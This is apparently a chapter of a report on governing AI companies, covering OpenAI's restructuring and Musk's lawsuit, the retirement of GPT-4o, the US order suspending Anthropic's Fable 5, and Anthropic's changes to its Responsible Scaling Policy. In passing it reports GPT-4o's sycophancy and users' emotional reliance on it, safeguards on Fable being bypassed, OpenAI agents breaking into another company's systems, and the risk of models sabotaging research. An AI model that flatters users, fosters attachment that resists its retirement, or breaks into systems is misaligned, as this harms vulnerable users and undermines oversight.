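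Losing the cap could prove very expensive for the nonprofit. Under the 2023 agreement, it would have received almost nothing until the outside investors had collected their estimated $261 billion, and everything after that. Now it gets its share of all profits from the start, but never gets everything above a cap. With a constant share of 26%, the two arrangements pay the nonprofit the same amount when total profits, *T*, satisfy

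*T* − 261 = 0.26 × *T*,

which gives about $353 billion. Below that figure, the nonprofit does better under the new arrangement. If profits reached $1 trillion, it would have received $739 billion under the cap and would receive $260 billion now. This is a rough comparison that leaves out employees' shares, later investors and the dilution of the foundation's stake. The cap also had some value for safety, since investors who had reached it would have gained nothing from further growth.

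Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, called the result a "substantial improvement" on that plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

The restructuring also added to OpenAI's commercial lock-in. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The new structure protects the directors' right to put safety first, but they now have a much larger spending commitment to consider when they use it.

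### How the safety committee has used its power

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks the board's attempt to do so in November 2023, although its failure supports his doubts about the nonprofit's control in practice.

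The safety committee provides better evidence. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not said which models it delayed, or for how long, so it is hard to know how much the company gave up. But even a short delay shows that the committee can interrupt OpenAI's commercial plans. Delaying a model is probably easier than removing a chief executive, because it does not make staff choose between their leader and the board.

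The committee's independence is less certain. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help oversee the company, and the committee's members are part-time directors. As of September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who would serve only the nonprofit. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the other directors agree, they may see little reason for the nonprofit to check the company's work.

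The campaigners assessed 20 commitments. They rated five as met and eight as presumably met, since OpenAI had published too little for anyone to be sure. They thought OpenAI might have breached three, including the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions. Their main reason for that last rating was that OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. They rated the other four as partly met, unclear or not yet due. The campaigners opposed the restructuring, so they are not neutral, but they also gave OpenAI credit for the committee's delays. A more neutral observer would also struggle to tell whether OpenAI has kept its commitments, because it has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right.

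### Musk's suit and the three-year limit

Musk asked for a much larger change than the attorneys general. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he accused Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated assets for their charitable purpose. He also sued Microsoft for helping them. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, to make OpenAI dismantle its for-profit business, and to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

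On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. She was holding a hearing on possible remedies when the verdict arrived. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jurors never reached the claim against Microsoft. They also did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business.

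A statute of limitations sets a deadline for bringing a lawsuit. The limit in this case was three years (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). For claims like Musk's, that period generally starts when the claimant knows, or should know, enough to sue. Musk sued in 2024, but the jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021 (Ars Technica, 2026, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*).

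Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitments after Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. If the jury had accepted that he could not have known of a breach before then, his suit would have been in time. The dispute shows why a gradual change is hard to challenge in court. OpenAI created a subsidiary in 2019, gave Microsoft more rights in 2021 and took a far larger investment in 2023. A donor who sued over the first step would have had little evidence that it harmed the mission, but waiting for better evidence from the later steps risked suing too late, because a court could find that the time limit for suing had started running years earlier.

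So the intervention window can close because of a legal deadline, even if the company could still afford to change. These deadlines exist for good reasons, since witnesses forget and other people invest money and build careers on arrangements that nobody has challenged. But they make Collingridge's problem particularly hard, because a claimant who misses the deadline cannot revive the claim with stronger evidence of harm. The two sides can agree to suspend the deadline while they gather evidence, though a company that expects to win because the claim is late has little reason to agree.

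The verdict left open whether OpenAI betrayed its mission and whether a court would have broken it up. Goldman recalled that most legal analysts had thought Musk's case was weak. Musk also owned a competing AI company, which gave him a commercial reason to sue. If he had won, the judge would still have had to decide whether to break up a business with thousands of employees and enormous contracts. Commercial lock-in might well have limited the remedy, but the case ended on the deadline before reaching that stage.

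Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He argued that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves and that the only question was when. The Decoder (2026) reported that the answers on the verdict form covered only the time limit. An appeal would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, including the date when Musk learned enough to sue.

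### Why the attorneys general succeeded

The attorneys general acted before OpenAI had completed the change, so deadlines for suing were not a problem. They would also have had more time than Musk to sue. California law gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, and Bonta expressly reserved all his rights in the agreement with OpenAI.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had legal authority over OpenAI because its founders set it up as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. Delaware's attorney general represents OpenAI's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", and California's supervises charitable assets in that state. But DeepMind's founders had only a private contract with Google, and no public official had the job of defending their mission. Anthropic is in a weaker position than OpenAI in this respect, because its trust comes from the company's own legal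 documents and no charity owns or controls the business.

Commercial lock-in helped the two attorneys general more than it hindered them, because OpenAI's need for investment in 2025 gave them a strong bargaining position. OpenAI wanted to give investors ordinary shares, and some of the money depended on completing the restructuring by a certain date. A long court fight would have been expensive even if OpenAI had eventually won. In November 2023, by contrast, the board had been defeated because OpenAI depended on its investors and staff.

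The officials had reasons to compromise too. In the first clause of the California agreement, OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in the state. The introduction mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the Californian economy. If a governor or attorney general drove OpenAI away, the state would lose some of that. This may help explain why the officials accepted the end of the profit cap, although they may also have thought an immediate stake of $130 billion was a fair exchange.

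The settlement is good evidence against the claim that nobody can control a large AI company's structure. OpenAI was among the most valuable private companies in the world, and it abandoned the central part of its plan. But the attorneys general were resisting a change that OpenAI wanted, which is easier than imposing one it does not want, and most of the safety powers in the agreement already existed. The attorneys general might have had much less influence over a company that was content with its structure and had no reason to ask for their approval.

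The foundation's control could still end, because its board is free to give up the Class N shares. Nearly all of that board's members also serve on the company's board. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which would give a large new group of people a financial stake in the company. California must receive 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to any change of control. Bonta's office would have no automatic veto, but it could use that time to negotiate or go to court.

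## Taking a model away from its users: GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5

Users and business customers played little part in the fights over who controls OpenAI. They matter much more when a company withdraws a model, because they lose it the same day. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it a day later after protests, and retired it for good in February 2026. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after releasing them, because the US government had ordered it to stop foreigners from using them.

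### Flattery and emotional reliance

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculated that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days after its release in May 2024. People inside OpenAI credited it with big increases in daily users, according to a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished. Researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on the users' preferences. People often prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model trained this way can become sycophantic, flattering users and confirming what they already believe.

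An update in April 2025 made the problem obvious. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had started rewarding the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the part of the training that limited flattery. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Withdrawing the update was easy because the old version was ready and users had not had time to grow attached to the new one.

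The restored version still flattered people, and more serious complaints followed. Doctors linked GPT-4o to delusions in some users. By February 2026 a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed somebody else. A support group, the Human Line Project, said most of the 300 cases of delusion it had collected involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default for so long that it might account for most cases even if other models were equally harmful.

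OpenAI's own tests are better evidence. For *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers from difficult conversations. An updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o on self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer when the user seemed emotionally reliant on the model. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the figures don't show how often GPT-4o failed in ordinary use, and the experts agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Still, the results suggest that vulnerable users were safer with the newer model.

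*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. This lock-in is unusual because the same warmth that harmed some users made others fight to keep the model, so withdrawing it became harder as the reasons to do so grew.

### The removal and return of August 2025

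On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users got no notice period. When they opened an old GPT-4o conversation, ChatGPT continued it with GPT-5. Software companies that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface (API) could keep using it.

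ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. In October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be around a million people. Some of those who objected wrote as if a friend had died. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a comparison of Japanese and English reactions, quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning". Others complained that GPT-5 had disrupted the way they worked.

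At about noon the next day, Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20-a-month plan. VentureBeat reported that on 12 August he extended this to all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users did not get it back.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the campaign's #keep4o hashtag from between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. Posts that complained about losing the choice of model were nearly twice as likely to include demands for rights or a say in decisions (28% against 15%). Among the 31 posts that used words like "forced" or "imposed", 52% included such demands. Reactance would predict this pattern. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under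 a protest hashtag are not typical users.

The protesters could also hurt OpenAI by cancelling their subscriptions. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) connected the reversal with customer cancellations. OpenAI has not said how many customers cancelled, but because restoring an existing model was easy, even a modest loss might have been enough to change its decision.

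### The retirement of February 2026

Over the next six months OpenAI made GPT-4o easier to retire, whether or not it intended to. Only paying users could use the model, and they had to select it in a submenu for each new chat. In September ChatGPT began moving some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had picked. OpenAI had announced this as a way to give people in acute distress more helpful answers. The change also partly withdrew GPT-4o by removing it from some of the conversations where it could do the most harm.

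OpenAI also gave the replacement models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, settings for warmth and enthusiasm, along with better support for creative work. At a public question session in late October, Altman said that GPT-4o was harming some users but would stay available to paying adults, at least for now.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

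That figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it, because it appears to count everyone on ChatGPT, including free users who had no access to the model. If one in twenty users paid for ChatGPT, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could have chosen GPT-4o. The Wall Street Journal thought the 0.1% might still be hundreds of thousands of people.

The second protest was larger than the first. Wu collected 61,846 posts that 6,270 accounts made with the same hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that posting peaked around the retirement. More than 20,000 people signed petitions. OpenAI did not back down this time, and the number of posts gradually declined.

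Of the 22,879 posts in which Wu's analysis found an explicit reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with it, and 28% said that nothing else was an adequate replacement. Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a history of working together. GPT-4o mini classified the posts, so the exact percentages may be somewhat inaccurate, but both studies found more attachment than practical dependence among the protesters.

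Even then, OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-4o completely. On 17 February it removed the API version closest to the one in ChatGPT, but it kept an older version from November 2024. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some people were making their own replacements. Anyone who did this through the API could keep using a version of GPT-4o without some of ChatGPT's protections, such as the automatic switch to another model in sensitive conversations.

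### Safety, cost and product design

OpenAI probably removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 mainly for product design reasons. Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* reports that Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said people found choosing between models "really cognitively overwhelming" and that cost was not the reason for the removal. Many users had stayed with the year-old default and missed the improvements in newer models.

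OpenAI also had a safety reason to remove GPT-4o. Shortly before launching GPT-5, the company admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Later that month, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. But safety was probably not the main reason for the removal, since OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

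By February 2026 safety seems to have mattered more. In its announcement, OpenAI cited low usage, better replacements and a wish to concentrate on the models most people use, but did not give safety as a reason. But according to people briefed on the decision, officials said in internal meetings that they were retiring GPT-4o partly because they had found its potential for harm difficult to contain. A company facing 13 lawsuits has good reason not to call its product dangerous in public, though it also benefits if reporters hear that it acted out of concern for users.

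Cost is harder to assess. Altman restricted another old model, GPT-4.5, to the most expensive plan because it "costs a lot of GPUs" (the chips that run the models), but he did not say this about GPT-4o. Keeping any old model available takes some computing power and staff time, but OpenAI paid for that for six months.

Those six months were also less safe for subscribers, who kept using a model that did worse than its replacement in OpenAI's own tests. But suddenly removing GPT-4o could hurt people who relied on it for emotional support. One user told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt. A short transition, with automatic switching for sensitive conversations, was probably safer than leaving GPT-4o fully available or removing it overnight.

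### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic made Fable generally available with strong safeguards, and released Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the directive the most significant American step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

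CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not told Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic could be sure of obeying only by disabling both models for all customers. With a few weeks' notice, it might have kept them running for some Americans, since two weeks later the government approved a set of US organisations to use Mythos again.

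The government acted after researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud supplier, got round Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it. David Sacks, who co-chaired the president's science council, claimed that the White House had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei had declined (Wheatley, 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*).

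If Sacks was right, Anthropic was unwilling to withdraw its new model voluntarily even in its first week. Commercial interest may explain that, since the company had just filed confidentially to sell shares and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). But Anthropic also thought the evidence was weak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that recalling models over such narrow weaknesses would essentially stop new releases if the same standard applied to the whole industry.

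Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. Some evidence also supported the government's side. On the day of the release, a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute said his team had bypassed the safeguards within hours and made "substantial progress" towards a method that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour.

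Customers lost the most capable model they could buy, but Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Most had used Fable for no more than three days, so few could have built much around it, and companies that had just switched from Opus could presumably switch back quickly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised business customers to consider how deeply they had built such models into their systems and what they would need to keep operating.

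### The terms of return

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so customers got back a slightly less useful product.

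Anthropic also promised to:

- give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test them before release
- report serious weaknesses and misuse quickly
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- work with the government and other companies towards a common, voluntary standard.

Fable returned to Anthropic's apps and API worldwide on 1 July, and to other companies' cloud services later. Mythos remained limited to approved US organisations, as ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported. In the meantime, the administration had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government approved. This was a less disruptive response to the same kind of worry, because customers don't have to replace a model they have never had.

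### What the shutdown cost Anthropic

Anthropic has not published how much revenue it lost in June. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported only that Anthropic's share prospectus listed lost revenue and business disruption among the possible results of government action. Revenue in the third quarter was higher than in the whole first half of the year, so any lasting damage was small compared with the company's growth. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but the shutdown is unlikely to be the main reason because Fable was back on the first day of the quarter.

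The research company FutureSearch estimated the ban's effect on Anthropic's plan to sell shares. Under its pessimistic forecast, the ban could have delayed the sale until April 2028. After the government lifted the controls, the pessimistic date moved up to 2027, and the pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value rose from about $627 billion to $720 billion. The median forecast for the sale date moved by only a few weeks, from December to November 2026. These are one forecaster's estimates, not measured losses.

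### Why one withdrawal failed and two held

| | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 | Fable 5, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time since release | 451 days | 641 days | 3 days |
| Notice | None | 15 days | None |
| Main dependence | Emotional attachment, some work | Emotional attachment in a much smaller group | Business and professional use, barely begun |
| Substitute | GPT-5, released the same day | GPT-5.2, with adjustable warmth | Opus 4.8, already in use |
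| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | The US government |
| Outcome | Reversed for paying users within days | Permanent | Returned after 19 days with stricter safeguards |

The second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o held, even though the model was more than six months older and its defenders were better organised. Under the simple form of the lock-in argument, a product gets harder to withdraw as it ages, but by then most people had moved to newer models. The phase-out of leaded petrol also relied on this kind of gradual replacement. A company can therefore reopen an intervention window by moving users to something else first, provided that the danger can wait.

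Users seem to tolerate losing a model if they have an adequate substitute, but what counts as adequate depends on why they use the model. A programmer who loses Fable needs another model that can do most of the same work, and Opus 4.8 could do that without being as good at hacking. Someone attached to GPT-4o wants that particular personality, and the more closely a replacement copies it, the more likely it is to have the same harmful effects. OpenAI tried to solve this by letting people adjust the warmth of its newer models, but many protesters did not accept them as a replacement.

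Switching to another company's model takes longer than going back to an older one. Fortune reported that by mid-June 2026 the Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. The department was keen to leave and had a large budget, but it still had not finished more than three months after clashing with Anthropic.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic faced that problem, because both kept other models running throughout. Their customers could stay, and most of the income could continue. So neither case shows whether a lab could survive withdrawing all its models, or what would happen to customers with no other model to use. Neither company voluntarily gave up its most important product for safety, either. GPT-4o was a minor product by the time OpenAI retired it, and Anthropic withdrew Fable under orders.

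The June shutdown shows that an outside authority can make a very valuable company withdraw its best model within hours, even if the company disagrees. Whether that makes people safer depends on the quality of the government's evidence, which was disputed. Anthropic has since proposed that companies and governments score such weaknesses by how much new ability they give an attacker, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to find and use. An agreed scale would make it easier to tell a minor flaw from one that justifies a recall.

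Amazon's role also complicates the idea that those who depend on a company resist safety interventions. As an investor and supplier, Amazon stood to lose if Anthropic's business suffered. It still told the government about the weakness, and its chief executive reportedly made the calls that led to the shutdown.

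## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to the stock market

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 because the US government ordered it to. In September 2023, the company had promised to hold back dangerous models on its own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk published that month, committed it to pause if a model became dangerous before the safeguards for it were ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, nine months before it sold shares to the public.

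A promise like this is one possible way around Collingridge's dilemma, because the company commits to a plan before pausing becomes difficult. But the promise is only useful if the company keeps it as it grows.

### How the 2023 rule worked

In the RSP, Anthropic defined levels of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards each level required. It called these AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before a model reached that level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe without adequate protection.

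The rule worked only if Anthropic noticed the danger in time, so the company tested its models at least every three months, and whenever their effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, had grown fourfold. The tests were also supposed to leave a sixfold margin, meaning that a model would need at least six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If its effective compute had grown fourfold by the next test, it would still need at least 1.5 times what it had by then, which would give the company some warning.

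In October 2024 Anthropic admitted several small lapses, which its policy page still lists (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, and those in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal, and it was probably right. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin, because the science of testing was not mature enough to support one.

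The rule did make Anthropic build safeguards that it might otherwise have put off. The third level, ASL-3, required classifiers that block dangerous requests, controls on who could bypass them, and better security against model theft. But on 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to protect a model from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the few employees who could steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3. Anthropic may be right about the risk, but the timing shows that a company can easily change its own rule just before the rule applies.

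The pause commitment also had an escape clause. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the clause to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in that case it would press the US government to regulate. The promise therefore already depended on what rivals did 16 months before Anthropic withdrew it.

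### What version 3.0 kept and what it dropped

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 | Depends on rivals? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Stop training or release if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay in two specific situations | Yes |
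| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better | No |
| Security against theft by governments | Required at a higher level | Recommended for the industry | Yes |
| Models that can do AI research | Make a case that the risks are acceptable once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Recommend such a case to the industry, at a higher threshold; alone, pursue research goals and report on them | Partly |
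| Planning ahead | Safeguards set for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards set for one level | No |
| Reporting | Reports on abilities and safeguards | An overall risk report every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals | No |
| A rival's better safeguard | No promise | A "significant effort" to match it if the cost is similar, without necessarily delaying | Yes |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic cannot yet match them.

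Anthropic did not promise to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. People worried about AI tend to fear this situation most.

Anthropic replaced the old threshold in the AI research row with one further away when it was close to reaching it. Reaching the old threshold, at which a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, would have required the company to prove that the risks were acceptable. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its judgements were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic did address the problem by publishing a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work.

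#### Later versions

Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still pause in other situations. In April 2026, version 3.1 made clear that it could, and Anthropic said this had always been true. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 said the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This is a rather weak statement of intent, because any company is free to consider a pause.

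Other revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising complete risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information. It also specified that a model would not cross the AI research threshold if AI tools were dramatically speeding up research but overall progress was no faster because other sources of progress had slowed. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on 2 December.

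### Did Anthropic break a pledge?

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely" and argued that no company could currently meet the highest standards of security against theft.

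Another reason, which has received less attention, is that the old rule gave Anthropic an incentive not to find out whether a model had crossed a threshold. If its testers found that one had, the company might have to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop. This is a serious problem for any rule of this kind, because intervening in time requires good evidence as well as the ability to act. Removing the penalty should make Anthropic's reports more honest, but it also means that an alarming report need not lead to any action.

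The critics argue that Anthropic let people think the promise was binding, benefited from their trust, and withdrew the promise before having to give anything up for it. Williams and Freund agree that many people took it as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative", mainly because they thought Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They warmed to it after studying it more closely, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

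They compared three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but that would have given it a reason to exaggerate how little its own models added to the danger. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise and explain why.

I think they overlooked a fourth option, a promise of a short delay with a fixed maximum length. An open-ended pause was the hardest kind to keep, but a lab could keep a promise of a short delay without giving up its competitive position, and the delay would give governments and rivals time to respond to the warning.

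Anthropic changed its policy openly and never had to break the old one. But people had relied on the promise because it was supposed to hold when a pause became costly, so withdrawing it as that moment approached did much of the same damage as breaking it would have.

Version 3.0 also left most of the judgement to management. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a designated staff member decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the trust need to approve it only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Williams and Freund suggested that the board should also approve releasing any model above a certain level of ability. This would have been a small burden for Anthropic and would have helped make up for the missing pause rule.

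### The company that grew around the policy

Anthropic had been selling access to Claude for about six months when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The growth rate in its prospectus implies revenue of about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025.

| Period | The policy | The business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Anthropic publishes the pause commitment | Claude goes on sale |
| First half of 2025 | Anthropic adds new thresholds and narrows its security standard | Revenue of about $1.2 billion |
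| First half of 2026 | Anthropic drops the pause commitment | Revenue of $16.28 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Version 3.4 takes effect; Amodei calls for slower progress | Revenue of $17.0 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model but leaves the policy unchanged | The share sale raises $81.3 billion |

In August, Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. According to The Next Web, the company filed confidentially on 1 June to sell shares, and on 5 June it published a paper calling for the leading labs to slow down together.

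The policy became looser as the company grew, which is what one would expect if the lock-in argument is right. But rivals were also improving quickly over the same period, and one company's history isn't enough to tell the effects of growth and competition apart.

#### Who could order a delay

If Amodei and Anthropic's board want to delay a model, outside shareholders who object can sell their shares but probably cannot outvote them, because the trust and the founders control most of the votes. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way*, complained that the company seemed to want Wall Street's money without giving investors much say, but this arrangement is useful for safety interventions.

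The same arrangement makes it hard for anyone else to force a delay on an unwilling management. The trust could replace directors, but it has no veto over the RSP, which the board can change after consulting the trust. If the trustees neglected their duty, few people could take them to court. Under the terms that Anthropic's lawyers described in 2023, the company could enforce the trust, and so could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. The lawyers did not list members of the public, for whose benefit the trust exists. The company and its shareholders both have a financial interest in the company's growth.

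#### What six weeks would cost

Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in purchase and lease commitments, of which $70.7 billion, or about $1.4 billion a week, is due in the twelve months after September 2026. If Anthropic had to pay for all of this capacity during a six-week delay and got nothing from it, it would waste about $8.2 billion, nearly seven times its revenue in the first half of 2025.

The commitments also make later delays more expensive. At the later average of about $117 billion a year, the same six weeks would cost around $13.5 billion. The lock-in argument is right that delaying gets more expensive for Anthropic each year.

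But the share sale left Anthropic with roughly $212 billion on hand, and six wasted weeks would use up less than 4% of it. Delaying one training run should cost much less, because the company can use the computers to serve customers, test models or do safety research in the meantime. A late model could also reduce revenue, and a 10% drop for one quarter would cost Anthropic another $1.7 billion at the third quarter's level.

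So growth raised the cost of a short delay in dollars but lowered it as a share of what the company could spend. This is the opposite of what happens to the invented lab with a fixed $400 million at the start. A long delay would take up a larger share, because the cash runs down while the contracts keep growing, and a company that stopped improving its models might struggle to raise more money.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

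In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI models. He had become convinced of this because AI had started to speed up the building of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that July. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over huge numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

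He proposed that labs admit independent evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, but the other two proposals required other companies and governments to act. He added that pacing did not mean halting training.

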